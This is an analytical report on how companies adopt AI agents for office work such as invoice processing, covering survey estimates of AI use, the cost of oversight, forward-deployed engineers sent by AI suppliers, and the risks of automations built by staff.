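Plumb (2026), in *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls*, reports that 75% of companies using autonomous agents in July allowed some changes to live software without human review or planned to within a year. The share fell to 56% in August. Company policy rarely changes that fast, so part of the drop may come from differences in who answered each month.

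The EY figures suggest that some companies have gone further with agents than their safeguards justify. Only 65% said they could stop an agent or withdraw its access immediately. In the past year, 99% had at least one problem or near miss that required someone to step in, although EY didn't ask how serious these were.

### Are these tests too cautious, or too lax?

One objection is that the tests hold agents to a higher standard than people. Clerks make mistakes too, and companies let them approve small expenses without review. Checking everything can also cost more than it saves. If an agent gets 2% of 1,000 monthly claims wrong and each error costs $40, the company loses $800 a month. Paying a clerk to spend four minutes checking each claim would cost about $2,700 a month and save at most $800.

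Anthropic similarly argues that good oversight means being able to step in when it matters rather than approving every action. Its experienced users approved fewer actions in advance but interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Interrupting works when a programmer is watching the agent, but a clerk responsible for 1,000 claims isn't watching any of them, so she needs alerts and samples to review instead.

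The objection is right about tasks where losses are small and reversible, which is why the table lists several of them as tasks agents can do alone. It is less convincing for bank details, because someone must phone the supplier whether an agent or a clerk handles them. Recruiters are fallible, and an agent might judge applicants more fairly. Before relying on that, a company should run the blind comparison described above, and in the EU it must also follow the law.

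The opposite, more serious objection is that each task may be safe by itself while the whole process isn't. For example, a company might let an agent update suppliers' phone numbers without human review, since a wrong number seems harmless and is easy to correct. A fraudster could then request a new phone number in March and a new bank account in April. When a clerk calls the number on file to verify the new account, the call would reach the fraudster.

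Spending limits can fail in the same way. If an agent can pay invoices of up to $500 without human approval, someone who gets a fake supplier into the system can send 100 invoices for $490 each and collect $49,000. The company also needs a limit on the total it pays each new supplier.

Reviewers can become overloaded too. A company may test ten tasks one at a time and find that a careful clerk catches most errors in each. If each of the ten agents then sends her 30 cases a day, at four minutes per case, she has 20 hours of checking in an eight-hour day. The test results hold only with the same level of oversight, so the company has to count her total workload before it adds another agent.

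A company can find dangerous combinations by tracing every route by which an outside message could lead to a payment, a new login or the release of confidential data. Each route should include at least one person or fixed check that the sender can't influence. In the phone number example, the company could require the clerk to call the old number before accepting new contact details, just as it requires a call before accepting new bank details.

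## Whether companies know what agents could do for them

All this planning assumes that a company has considered using agents. If most companies haven't, they may be missing savings they could have now. But if they have, and decided that the savings wouldn't cover the cost, low use reflects sound judgement, and telling them more about the technology would change little.

### How many companies use AI

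Estimates of AI use in American business range from about a quarter to more than three-quarters, depending on what they count. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (Kent Applied) and *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) give recent results from the Census Bureau's fortnightly survey of businesses. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) gives a figure from Ramp, a company-card provider that can see what its customers pay for. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the Census survey with two others.

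| What counts | Period | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that used AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 21 September to 4 October 2026 | 24.6% | Kent Applied |
| The same, for firms with 250 or more staff | Average of six surveys to 4 October 2026 | 40.7% | Willison |
| Ramp customers that paid for an AI product that month | September 2026 | 55.9% | Benaich |
| Workers who use generative AI in their job | November 2025 | 41% | Allen |
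| Workers whose firm uses AI, according to its senior executives | November 2025 | 78% | Allen |

Counting firms gives a much lower figure for AI use than counting workers because most firms are tiny. About 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees, while the 0.9% with at least 250 employ more than half of all workers. Suppose 95 firms have five staff each and five have 400 each. If 20 of the small firms and four of the large ones use AI, 24% of firms use it, but 69% of workers are at a firm that does.

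Allen thinks the surveys probably disagree mainly because of such differences in what they count, but weighting by firm size can't explain the whole gap. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, when Census researchers weighted their own results by employment, the share rose only from 18% to 32%, still far below 78%. Who answers probably matters too. In late 2025, about a tenth of Census respondents said they didn't know whether their firm used AI. A senior executive is more likely to know, but may also feel pressure to say yes.

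Ramp's customers aren't a random sample of firms, and a payment doesn't show that anyone used the product. But Ramp's figure leaves out free tools and AI features inside other software, as the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) points out.

Older Census figures are lower partly because the Bureau asked a narrower question. Until November 2025 it asked whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services". This left out simple tasks such as drafting emails, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). It also left out most internal processes, so a furniture maker that used an agent to match invoices could truthfully have answered no. The Bureau now asks about "any of its business functions", and Goldschlag notes that the share of firms using AI rose from 10% in September 2025 to 17.3% in November.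 Firms can't have changed that much in two months, so most of the jump must come from the wording. The later rise to 24.6% is real growth, since the question stayed the same. On 19 October 2026, because of an executive order, the Bureau changed the wording again, to "Super Intelligence". This change may affect later results.

We can learn little about agents even from the broader question, because it counts a shop owner who asks a chatbot to improve a newsletter the same as a company whose agent handles every invoice. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) examines what firms do with AI, using extra questions that the Census Bureau asked from November 2025 to early 2026. About 117,000 businesses answered, roughly 10% of those contacted. Among firms that used AI, 57% used it in three or fewer functions. The most common functions were sales and marketing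 (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%).

Bonney and colleagues also found that 66% used AI only to help staff with their tasks, not to replace tasks or create new ones, but that percentage seems to leave out many users. According to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, which gives national figures beside the state's, about half of AI-using firms reported none of the effects that the Bureau listed. Only 10.1% said AI had replaced an employee's task. Since about 18% of firms used AI at the time, that is roughly 2% of all firms, and most of those had replaced only a small number of tasks. Agents have improved a lot since then, but at the start of 2026 almost no American firm had handed over much of its work.

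### What "not applicable" means

The Census Bureau also asked firms with no plans to use AI in the next six months for their reasons, and firms could choose more than one. *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using AI* (Smith, 2026) reports the answers for that state, where overall rates of AI use are close to the national ones.

| Reason | Share of North Carolina firms with no plans to use AI | What it suggests |
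|---|---|---|
| Not applicable to the business | 63% | Anything from careful judgement to no thought at all |
| Lack of knowledge | 22% | The firm doesn't know what AI can do |
| Privacy or security | 22% | The firm sees a risk, rightly or wrongly |
| Technology not mature enough | 13% | The firm doubts that AI is good enough |
| Too expensive | 7% | The firm has some idea of the price |
| Lack of skilled staff | 6% | The firm has nobody to install or run it |

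The national share for "not applicable" is similar. The office rental company WeWork calculated it as 61.6% from the Census data, according to Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *TIME's 2026 Best Colleges Ranking*. In North Carolina, 56.4% of all firms had no plans to use AI, so more than a third of the state's firms consider it irrelevant to them.

The NC Department of Commerce concludes that perceived irrelevance is a bigger barrier than cost. The figures don't quite support this, because owners who think AI is irrelevant have no reason to find out what it costs. Some of the 63% might well find it too expensive if they looked.

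Many companies that tick "not applicable" are probably right in practice, even if an agent could do some of their work. For example, a roofing firm with six employees might receive about 25 supplier invoices a month. AI can't lay tiles, but an agent could process the invoices. In the earlier example where a typical error cost $100, the agent saved $5.80 per invoice, which would be $145 a month here. If the agent costs $20,000 to set up, the roofing firm would need more than 11 years to recover the money. A company with 1,000 invoices a month would need less than four months.

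That answer can become wrong without the owner noticing. If the firm's accounting software adds an invoice agent for $30 a month, the setup cost almost disappears. Similarly, a manager who found a chatbot useless in 2024 may have been right and still be wrong about today's agents.

Other owners are mistaken. Some people the Census Bureau interviewed about its old question on AI use answered no but turned out to be using AI in hiring, project management or accounting, according to documents quoted in Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*. The question's narrow wording explains part of this, but some may not have thought of a feature in their accounting software as AI. Likewise, a wholesaler who associates AI with chatbots might not think of using it for the purchase orders her staff retype every morning.

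Owners can also tick "not applicable" just to get past the question quickly, so the answer doesn't show whether they have never thought about AI or have already priced three products. To find out, an interviewer could ask which office work takes the most time, describe how a similar firm automated it, and then repeat the question.

Differences between industries suggest that sound judgement explains a good part of why many firms don't use AI. In the national figures Smith gives, 38% of firms in the information sector and 34% in professional services used AI, compared with 9% in construction and 5% in agriculture. Use is highest where people work mostly at desks, as we would expect if firms were judging reasonably well. But people with desk jobs also hear more about AI, so ignorance in other industries could explain some of the difference.

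Each firm counts once in these percentages, so they mostly describe businesses too small to have an accounts department and reveal little about large companies.

### Who knows the work and who knows the tools

In a large company, the necessary knowledge may be split among several people. The clerk who handles the chair supplier knows that it sends large orders in two loads. An IT engineer knows that an agent can look up past deliveries before it queries a shortfall. But the clerk doesn't know that agents can do this, and the engineer has never dealt with a short delivery, so neither has a reason to suggest it. Their managers may know less than either, because they see how many invoices the team paid but not which drafts the clerk deleted.

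Snyder argues in *If it's easy to build AI agents, why is it so hard?* that nearly all office workers could name their most time-consuming task, but that most think of an agent as something a developer builds. When Snyder suggested that an investor in AI companies build one for her own research, the investor declined because she wasn't technical and was afraid of messing something up. Some employers encourage staff to build agents, but their security teams withhold the data the agents would need, or their managers treat time spent experimenting as time away from the job.

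People with more authority in a company tend to have less practice with AI. Chatterji and colleagues matched job titles to 17.4 million ChatGPT messages from 1,764 organisations, six months after each had bought the enterprise version. Early-career staff sent about eight or nine more messages a week than the average active user at the same firm. Analysts and marketing staff were also heavy users, while managers and executives sent fewer messages than average. OpenAI puts the gap between early-career staff and executives at 13 messages a week. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, executives averaged only 1.5 hours of AI use a week.

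So the department head who could drop an approval rule may have little experience with AI, and the trainee who uses it all day may not know why the rule exists. But message counts are only a rough measure of knowledge, since an executive can learn a lot from one good demonstration. Most of the messages were ordinary chat, and people learn little from that about what an agent can do with access to the accounting system. Chatterji and colleagues also couldn't tell which groups were least likely to use ChatGPT at all, because they didn't know how many people each firm employed in each role.

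A company may also fail to learn what its own staff have already automated. Suppose four clerks each find a way to save ten hours of a 40-hour week. If they tell their manager, the company could give them more work or cut one of the four jobs, so they may prefer to keep quiet and have ten easier hours a week. They may also worry about how using AI makes them look. In the experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), about 30% of the workers who answered the question asked for their feedback to omit information about their reliance on AI. Snyder adds that managers tend to praise the person who stayed up late to finish a report more than the one who built an agent to write it.

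Fear of losing jobs may not be the usual motive for hiding AI use, though. Yotzov and colleagues found that employees expected AI to increase employment at their firms by 0.5% over three years, while executives expected a small cut. It is hard to know how common hidden use is. In the Census survey, 23% of firms said their workers used AI for work tasks, more than the 18% that used it as a business. But as the trade publication TechInformed notes, firms answered for their workers, so the figure can't include use that workers hid from them. A company that wants to find out could promise not to cut jobs because of anything staff disclose, and let them keep some of the time they save.

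### What changed when people got information or tools

Experiments are the most direct way to tell whether firms don't know what agents could do for them or have considered agents and decided against them. If firms change what they do after learning about new uses, they probably didn't know enough before.

The INSEAD experiment described earlier, in which start-ups found 44% more uses for AI after learning how other firms had reorganised, comes closest to doing this. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, reports that every start-up received access to leading models, credits to pay for them and technical training. A lack of tools or technical skills therefore can't explain why the start-ups that didn't learn about other firms found fewer uses. The researchers use the term "mapping problem" for the difficulty of discovering where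 AI is valuable in a firm's own work.

Some of the uses were internal processes. One field-services start-up replaced its dispatching, bookkeeping, scheduling and debt collection with a series of AI modules. *Mapping AI into Production* reports that the start-ups with the case studies were also 18% more likely to win paying customers and sought 39.5% less outside capital, while their demand for labour didn't change.

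So not knowing what AI could do for them can hold back even start-ups with free access to AI and training in it. The experiment is weaker evidence of how much other companies would gain, because a start-up can double its revenue by winning a few customers. One in the programme went from nothing to $40,000 in ten weeks. The case studies may also have done more than inform the founders, for example by convincing them that reorganising was worth the risk.

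Ordinary AI training may not solve the mapping problem. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) describes a trial of a few days' self-directed training and defines competence with AI as practical skills such as writing precise prompts and checking the output. A clerk could learn these skills without realising that an agent can search old delivery records.

Established firms have responded to information more cautiously. Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025), in *Beliefs about Bots*, surveyed German tax advisers between November 2024 and April 2025, asking what share of the core tasks in four jobs a computer could do. They then showed a random part of the sample a government research institute's estimates, which were 100% for tax clerks, 80% for certified tax assistants, 62% for tax advisers and 57% for auditors. The advisers' own estimates had been considerably lower, and those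 who saw the institute's figures raised theirs, especially for the clerks. They also became more open to adopting AI, more likely to plan training for their staff, and more optimistic about revenue and profit. Neither their hiring plans nor the number of jobs they advertised changed.

The advisers may have been closer to the truth than the institute, although Brüll and colleagues conclude that employers underestimate how much they could automate. The institute's figures describe what is technically possible, whatever the cost, and its 100% for clerks rests largely on ordinary accounting software that already existed. If software could do everything a tax clerk does, it would be odd for so many firms to still employ clerks. The experiment therefore shows that information changes employers' beliefs and plans, but not that their earlier beliefs were wrong. Firms that planned to adopt AI were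 also looking for products, but looking for a product is a much earlier step than having an agent run a client's payroll.

People who are given a tool don't always use it. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, in which randomly chosen customer-service workers got an AI assistant that suggested replies. Of these workers, 17.9% never used it and 6.2% used it in every chat. Newer workers and those with lower customer ratings tended to use it more. That seems reasonable, since an experienced worker with happy customers has less to gain. But average use rose during the experiment, so some workers probably needed time to discover what the assistant was good for.

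### Whether companies learn from experience

If companies start out not knowing what agents could do for them, they should find more uses as they gain experience. Chatterji and colleagues found that firms that had bought ChatGPT Enterprise by June 2025 were generating about four times as much text with it by March 2026. Learning doesn't seem to be the main cause, because each firm's use would then have taken off a certain number of months after it started. Use sped up in early 2026 at new and old customers alike, which suggests a common cause. Better models are the obvious candidate, which would suggest that the technology had been limiting use. But a wave of publicity about AI could have had the same effect by informing all the firms at once.

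Firms are also good at predicting their own use of AI. In January 2026, 17.7% of firms in the Census survey were using it, and their answers implied that 22.4% would be by July, close to the actual 21.7%. Most firms that adopt AI therefore seem to have planned to. But a firm that has overlooked a valuable use of AI will also correctly predict that it won't adopt it.

A large company could investigate its own case more directly by having someone who builds agents spend a week with the accounts team, watch what the clerks do, and list the tasks an agent could take over at a reasonable cost. The company would then check how many of those tasks anyone had already considered. If the team had rejected most of them for reasons that still hold, its low use of agents reflected sound judgement. If the list contains ten worthwhile tasks that nobody had proposed, the company didn't know what agents could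 do for it.

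## The engineering each deployment needs, and who does it

Once a company knows which ten tasks an agent could take over, someone still has to make the agent work with the company's software, rules and staff. The views also differ on how long this work will stay expensive. People who think companies use too few agents tend to see a temporary shortage of engineers that training and better tools will end. If Patel is right that agents don't learn on the job, companies will have to pay for much of this work again with every new task. If the limit is how companies organise work, the engineers will spend much of their time on rules that managers never settled, and faster programming won't make that part cheaper.

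### From the clerk's desk to a working agent

The work starts with finding out how the company really handles its invoices. The written procedure might tell clerks to match every invoice to a delivery record, but an engineer who sits beside a clerk for a week may find that the clerk phones the warehouse when a delivery note is late, accepts small price differences and keeps a private spreadsheet of suppliers that split deliveries. Ethan Barnes of Eranova, a company that automates office work with agents, says in TechTarget's *The rise of the AI forward-deployed engineer* that such workarounds determine whether a system gets beyond a pilot. Uber's chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, thinks process diagrams and documentation aren't enough to automate this kind of work. According to Forrester's *Forward-Deployed Engineers Are The Training Wheels For AI Reinvention*, Uber sent 30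 engineers to watch its finance, legal and HR staff for two weeks at a time.

The engineer then has to turn staff habits into rules. Past invoices might show that the clerk accepted nearly every price difference under $20, queried nearly every one over $60 and was inconsistent in between, while a colleague queried them all. The finance manager, not the engineer, has to choose the limit because it affects how much the company overpays, and getting that decision can take longer than programming it. Forrester, a research and advisory firm, argues that companies have decades of such logic in spreadsheets and in the heads of long-serving staff, where agents can't read it.

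The agent also has to reach the company's older software. A recent accounting program usually has an interface that lets other programs read and change its records, but an old warehouse program may offer only its screens or a nightly export file. If the two missing chairs arrive at ten in the morning, an agent relying on last night's file will still find 38 that afternoon and may ask the supplier for a needless correction. CIO Dive reports that only a fifth of the technology decision-makers in Workato's survey said their infrastructure was ready for agents.

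Old programs can also make it hard to give an agent narrow permissions. The role that lets a clerk enter invoices may let her edit supplier records as well, because whoever set it up trusted clerks with both. The engineer may have to build a separate function that only enters invoices and give the agent access to that instead.

Past invoices make good test cases, but the engineer has to restore the records to how they stood when each invoice arrived. For example, if an invoice for 40 chairs arrived when only 38 had been delivered, and the last two came later, the warehouse system now shows 40. An agent tested on today's records would never encounter the mismatch. The clerk who handled the invoice may also have made the wrong decision, so an experienced colleague should check the decisions used as correct answers. A random sample of 500 invoices will contain only about two of a type that makes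 up 0.4% of the total, so the engineer should add more of the rare types and score them separately to avoid distorting the overall error rate.

The agent will still be unable to process some invoices. If it stops on 120 a month and gives the clerk only the message "no match found", she may need 15 minutes for each, or 30 hours a month. If it passes on the order, delivery records and emails it has already found, she may need only five minutes for each, or ten hours a month. Barnes told TechTarget that every deployment runs into unusual cases, and buyers should find out whether the supplier has a way of handling them or sends them all back to the customer.

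Once the agent is running, someone has to watch for errors that don't hold up an invoice. In the earlier example, an agent missed an early-payment discount on 40 invoices a month for nine months. If clerks had been taking those discounts before, a monthly count of discounts taken would have fallen from about 40 to zero, and someone could have investigated straight away.

Much of this work comes back after the launch:

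| Work | What makes it necessary again |
|---|---|
| Watching how staff do the job | The company buys another firm or starts on a different process |
| Writing down the rules | A policy changes or a clerk finds a new exception |
| Connecting the software | Someone updates or replaces one of the programs |
| Setting permissions | The agent takes on a new kind of action |
| Building test cases | A new kind of invoice appears, or an error gets past the old tests |
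| Handling exceptions | The person who dealt with them changes jobs |
| Monitoring | It continues for as long as the agent runs |

A new model doesn't require all of this again, but someone should rerun the tests before it handles real invoices.

### Why many agents call fixed scripts

Many teams limit what an agent can get wrong by giving it tested scripts to call. Workato turns its set workflows, which it calls "recipes", into skills for its agents. Carter Busse, its chief information officer, described these skills to CIO Dive as "very deterministic and trusted and governed", because his own team creates them. A deterministic skill always produces the same result from the same input.

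For the chair invoice, the company could write a script that records invoices. The agent reads the PDF and passes the script the supplier's name, the order number, the quantity and the total. The script confirms that the order is open, looks for an earlier invoice with the same number, takes the bank details from the company's own records and saves a draft. The agent can't pass the script a bank account, so an instruction hidden in the PDF can't redirect the payment through this script.

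An agent that makes fewer decisions also has fewer chances to fail. If scripts that almost never fail handle 15 of the 20 steps in the earlier example, an agent that gets each of its steps right 99% of the time completes 95% of invoices correctly instead of 82%. Most of the remaining errors will be wrong inputs, because a script records whatever total it is given, even a wrong one.

A company that never automated the process with ordinary software has more of these scripts to write. "If you can't automate a process, you can't easily 'agentify' it," Kim Huffman, chief information officer of the software company Workiva, said in Workato's report. That seems about right for steps that change a company's records, but it is too strong for reading documents, where agents handle layouts that nobody could have scripted.

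### Engineers who work inside the customer's company

Few companies have staff who can do all of this, so suppliers have begun to send their own. A forward-deployed engineer (FDE) is a supplier's engineer who works inside a customer's organisation to build and install a working system there. The role comes from Palantir, a US data-analysis company whose customers were then mostly government agencies. They had highly sensitive data and often couldn't specify exactly what they needed, so Palantir placed engineers, known as Deltas, in their offices. Until 2016 it had more Deltas than software engineers, according to Orosz (2025), in *What are Forward Deployed Engineers, and why are they so in demand?*

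An FDE writes code for one customer and stays until the system is in use. A traditional consultant recommends changes or sets up standard software to match a list of requirements, while a support engineer waits for the customer to report a fault. Orosz adds that FDEs alternate between customers' teams and the supplier's product team, which helps the supplier learn what to fix. Salesforce's *Today's Hottest Role* says that after FDEs passed on requests from early customers, the company built tools for tracing how an agent reached an answer.

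However, this work overlaps with consulting. Deloitte has its own forward-deployed engineering practice, and several consultancies that have invested in OpenAI's deployment business offer similar services. In an interview for The Decoder's *OpenAI's deployment chief on Codex growth, falling AI prices*, Arnaud Fournier, that business's chief technology officer, did not clearly explain who does what.

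The suppliers describe broadly similar engagements. OpenAI (2026) first diagnoses where AI could be most valuable. The customer's managers and staff then help choose a few workflows, and the engineers design, build, test and install a system for each. Anthropic (2026) lists intake of possible uses, design, evals and sign-off before an agent goes into production. Evals are tests that score an agent on prepared cases, such as the old invoices above.

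At Salesforce, some FDEs work in "pods" of one strategist and two engineers. Each pod works for one customer at a time, for about three months or for as long as it takes to install an agent for one or two uses. The strategist chooses the uses and the engineers build the agent. OpenAI's internal FDE teams have one to five engineers and stay for several months to several years, according to Wallstreetcn's *Full Push for Enterprise AI Deployment!* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report.

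In one Salesforce case, a reservation platform was testing an agent that answered questions from its business customers. Before the FDEs arrived, the agent sometimes had no answer because its data library had a fault and it wasn't receiving updates to the help articles. The FDEs brought in Salesforce's product team and solved the problems within a week. A better model would not have helped, since the articles it needed were out of date.

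An FDE can build the invoice agent, but only the customer's managers can drop the department head's second approval. Rebecca Wettemann of the analyst firm Valoir told TechTarget that FDEs alone can't help companies that haven't decided who is accountable for what an agent does.

### What suppliers have committed

According to Forrester, four technology companies committed roughly $9 billion to this work between May and July 2026, and Google added $750 million for its partners.

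| Supplier | Announced sum | People | What the money is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deployment Company | More than $4 billion | About 150 at first, hundreds after a second acquisition | Expanding and buying other firms |
| Microsoft Frontier Company | $2.5 billion | 6,000 | Placing engineers and industry experts with customers |
| Ode with Anthropic | $1.5 billion | About 160 engineers | Building systems, mainly for mid-sized companies |
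| Amazon Web Services | $1 billion | Thousands | Engineers, but also customer credits, marketing and partners |
| Google Cloud | $750 million | Not given | Partner companies |

OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft announced their own figures. OpenAI's first 150 specialists came with Tomoro, a British consulting firm. The larger number reflects its agreement to buy Northslope, a firm founded by former Palantir staff. Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026) reported the agreement in July. Hellman & Friedman (2026), the investment firm that set up Ode with Anthropic and Blackstone, announced the launch without giving a sum. The $1.5 billion figure comes from Dina (2026), *Anthropic and Blackstone launch Ode, an AI implementation firm*, and the number of engineers comes from Parekh (2026), *AI: Frontier Labs' FDE Armies Battle for the Enterprise*.

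The sums are hard to compare. Amazon's figure includes credits and marketing funds, according to Constellation Research's *AWS launches forward deployed engineering unit with $1 billion investment* (2026). Directions on Microsoft (2026) reports that Microsoft's unit looks like a makeover of existing consulting groups and that it isn't clear whether the budget is new. The total therefore overstates how much new engineering customers will get.

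Forrester infers from the spending that customers' readiness, as well as model quality, is now holding back growth. The suppliers evidently think installation is limiting their sales. But they would also need engineers if the agents were too unreliable to use without custom checks, and we can't tell from the spending which problem the engineers are there to solve. Engineers in a customer's office can also help sell more of the supplier's products.

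### What the engagements have achieved

In the best-documented case, the Spanish bank BBVA, an investor in OpenAI's deployment business, had spent several months on a tool for analysing credit risk. Wallstreetcn reports that accuracy rose from less than 60% to 80% after an OpenAI engineer introduced a different design, in which some agents check the work of others. Fournier told The Decoder that the bank's system also improved sharply between GPT-5.0 and GPT-5.5, after OpenAI's researchers worked on how well the models understood documents. If 80% means that one answer in five is wrong, a person still needs to check the tool's answers.

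At LogicGate, which sells risk-management software, an agent built by Ode cut the setup time for new customers from 120 days to 90 or fewer. The project cost a few million dollars, according to Le Fil IA's *Ode, la société d'Anthropic soutenue par des fonds de capital-investissement* (2026), an AI-written French summary of an article in The Information. LogicGate also plans to sell the agent to other companies, which could bring in more money than the faster setup does.

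Uber reports larger savings in internal work. Over two months, 16 small teams cut the time needed to produce financial pacing reports from two days to ten minutes, and the time needed to allocate capital across 150 cities from 15 hours to 30 minutes. The engineers were Uber's own, so the result is stronger evidence for putting engineers beside finance staff than for hiring a supplier's engineers. The figures don't show how much time people now spend checking the reports.

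All these numbers come from companies involved in the projects, and none has a comparison group. Fournier says it is still early, because many of the systems now going live began six to twelve months ago. He offers no general formula for the return on investment and advises companies to start with a $20 Codex licence. That is a reasonable way to try out an agent, but it doesn't much help a finance chief decide whether to spend several million dollars.

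Charging for results would force both sides to measure them. Fewer than 10% of Ode's clients pay performance bonuses, Le Fil IA reports, although Ode wants more of them to. The two sides must first agree on a baseline, a target and a way to measure the gain, so Ode negotiates the terms after an exploratory phase in which it collects data. A smaller competitor, Hyde, ties nearly half of its contract revenue to results such as car sales.

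### Who gets the engineers first

The number of engineers limits how many companies can get this help. For example, 150 people in teams of three make 50 teams. If each team completes four engagements a year, roughly Salesforce's pace, that is 200 a year. OpenAI's investment and consulting partners sponsor more than 2,000 businesses, so one engagement for each would take at least ten years. With 600 people, it would take at least two and a half. Even then, each business would have agents for only one or two uses.

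Amazon plans shorter engagements with larger teams, at about 45 days with five or six engineers per customer (Quartz, 2026). At that rate, 1,000 engineers could complete about 1,450 engagements a year if no team waited between customers. Microsoft's 6,000 people could complete 8,000 a year in teams of three, but some of the 6,000 are salespeople.

Existing connections help determine which companies get deployment help first. OpenAI's deployment business gives priority to companies that have long worked with OpenAI. About half of Ode's clients belong to its investors, including at least six owned by Blackstone. Salesforce has offered its engineers free to selected customers, who must be nominated by their account executives. Amazon is looking for organisations that have finished experimenting, especially in finance, government and regulated industries.

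Large companies would have an advantage even without connections, because they can spread the cost over more cases. Suppose a supplier charges $25,000 a month per person, so a team of three costs $225,000 for three months. At the $5.80 saved per invoice in the earlier example, a company with 10,000 invoices a month recovers the money in about four months. A company with 1,000 needs more than three years, and the roofing firm with 25 would need over a century. These estimates don't include the cost of maintenance.

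Ode is meant to help mid-sized companies. Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) names community banks, mid-sized manufacturers and regional health systems, which it says lack the staff to build AI systems. But a project like LogicGate's would be too expensive for many of them.

Smaller firms will probably have to wait for their software vendors to do the engineering. A maker of accounting software can build one connection for thousands of customers, as Microsoft is doing with its invoice agent. Similarly, Anthropic's engineers are helping FIS, a financial technology company, build an agent for money-laundering investigations at banks. TechTarget explains that this arrangement spreads the cost across FIS's clients. A small firm that works in a standard way may get most of the benefit this way, but nobody will adapt the product to any unusual practices it has.

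### The risks of relying on a supplier's engineers

A company may find it hard to leave a supplier whose engineers built its processes. Forrester warns that data, workflows and knowledge accumulate around the supplier's platform until moving becomes expensive. Microsoft answers that its platform runs models from several developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Customers can therefore switch models, but they still depend on Microsoft's platform.

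Owning the software is better protection. Most of Ode's clients own what it builds and can keep using it, or even resell it, without paying royalties. Anthropic's engineering team tries to keep the software and license it to the customer, a condition that some companies have refused, according to Le Fil IA. But code written around one model may work badly with another, even if the customer owns it. A company that keeps its own test cases can run a competitor's model on them and see how much it would have to change.

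Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, warns that AI developers are collecting their customers' data and will eventually compete with those customers, Parekh reports. Palantir offers itself as protection against this, so the warning is partly a sales pitch. Fournier says OpenAI doesn't train on customers' data unless they explicitly ask it to. But OpenAI says it will reuse the most effective patterns from one deployment at other organisations. Most customers would like to receive such lessons, but may not want competitors to learn from their deployments.

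A supplier that judges what is safe to automate also has a conflict of interest, because it earns more when agents do more. Payment by results solves only part of this. If the supplier's bonus depends on how fast the company pays its invoices, the supplier can still earn it with an agent that misses every discount, and the company may discover the loss only after paying the bonus. The supplier's engineers may know better than anyone where agents tend to fail, so their advice is useful, but the company's own finance staff should set the acceptable error rate, keep some test cases that the supplier has never seen, and make the final decision.

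The engineers may also take knowledge with them when they leave. Amazon says its customers' engineers first watch its own engineers, then build alongside them, and finally run the system alone. It also leaves behind operating guides and a "semantic layer", a searchable map of the company's data and how it fits together. For the invoice agent, that map might show that two different supplier numbers in purchasing and accounting belong to the same firm. The map makes the company less dependent on what particular people know, although it can go out of date.

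TechTarget recommends making knowledge transfer a formal requirement. The customer could hold back part of the vendor's fee until its own staff have added a rule for a new supplier, repaired a broken connection and moved the agent to a different model, while the vendor's engineers only watch. If the staff can't do these things, they will have to call the vendor every time something changes.

### Whether coding agents will end the shortage

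Coding agents can write connections, scripts and tests, so they should let each engineer complete more projects. Amazon says its engineers use agents throughout and that this shortens deployments "from months to days", although its planned engagements last about 45 days. Two engineers built OpenAI's internal data agent, which is encouraging, but they already knew the company and had access to its data.

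How much time coding agents save depends on how much of the project is programming. Suppose the invoice agent project takes 12 weeks. The engineers spend three weeks watching clerks and agreeing on rules, four writing software, two waiting for security staff to approve access and three testing with the clerks. If coding agents make the programming four times as fast, the project takes nine weeks. The project would still take eight weeks if the programming took no time.

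Agents can shorten some of the other work too. They could search old emails for the reasons behind past exceptions, list cases that two clerks decided differently, or draft test cases for an expert to correct. The finance manager would then have better evidence for setting the limit on price differences, but she would still have to set it, and someone would still have to be accountable for the result.

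Cheaper projects could also increase demand for engineers. If the invoice project cost half as much, the company with 1,000 invoices a month would recover its cost in about 19 months, and many more companies would want such a project. Hyde's chief executive says demand has roughly doubled every month for three months. Salesforce cites figures showing that job advertisements for FDEs rose more than 800% between January and September 2025.

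The supply of deployment engineers is also growing. In October 2026 Anthropic announced a $100 million programme to train 10,000 of them at its customers and partners by the end of 2027. If they worked in teams of three and each team completed four engagements a year, they could complete about 13,000 engagements a year. That would be a large increase, though newly trained engineers may be slower than the former founders and senior specialists Ode employs.

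The shortage of people who can build agents therefore looks temporary, at least for common processes such as invoices. Settling rules, testing and monitoring seem more likely to remain necessary, because they have to be repeated whenever the company or its software changes. Forrester expects companies to rely on suppliers' engineers temporarily and eventually employ their own people for this work, as Uber already does. A model that learned on the job might take over some of it, but someone would have to check what the model had learned.

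### Automations that staff build themselves

Companies can also get around the shortage by letting the people who know the work build their own automations. OpenAI reports that BBVA's staff have created more than 20,000 GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT with saved instructions for a particular job, and frequently use about 4,000 of them. A clerk who builds one doesn't need an engineer to watch her for a week, because she already knows that the chair supplier splits its deliveries. She can also automate a task that takes two hours a month, for which no vendor would send a team.

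A GPT that drafts emails is much simpler than an agent that changes accounting records, and BBVA's numbers don't show how many of its GPTs do work like the agent's. Four in five are not in frequent use, which isn't necessarily a failure, since an idea that takes an afternoon to test can be worth trying even if such ideas seldom work. But staff can now also build automations that act in other programs, and those carry more risk.

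Suppose a clerk builds an agent to release blocked invoices when the price difference is under $50. It uses her login, so it can do anything she can. A colleague, who assumes that a person checks each invoice before releasing it, builds another agent that pays invoices as soon as they are released. Each agent saves time and seems harmless, but together they pay invoices that nobody has checked. If the finance manager then lowers the limit to $20, the first agent keeps using $50, because the manager doesn't know it exists. If the clerk leaves and IT closes her account, the releases stop and nobody else knows why.

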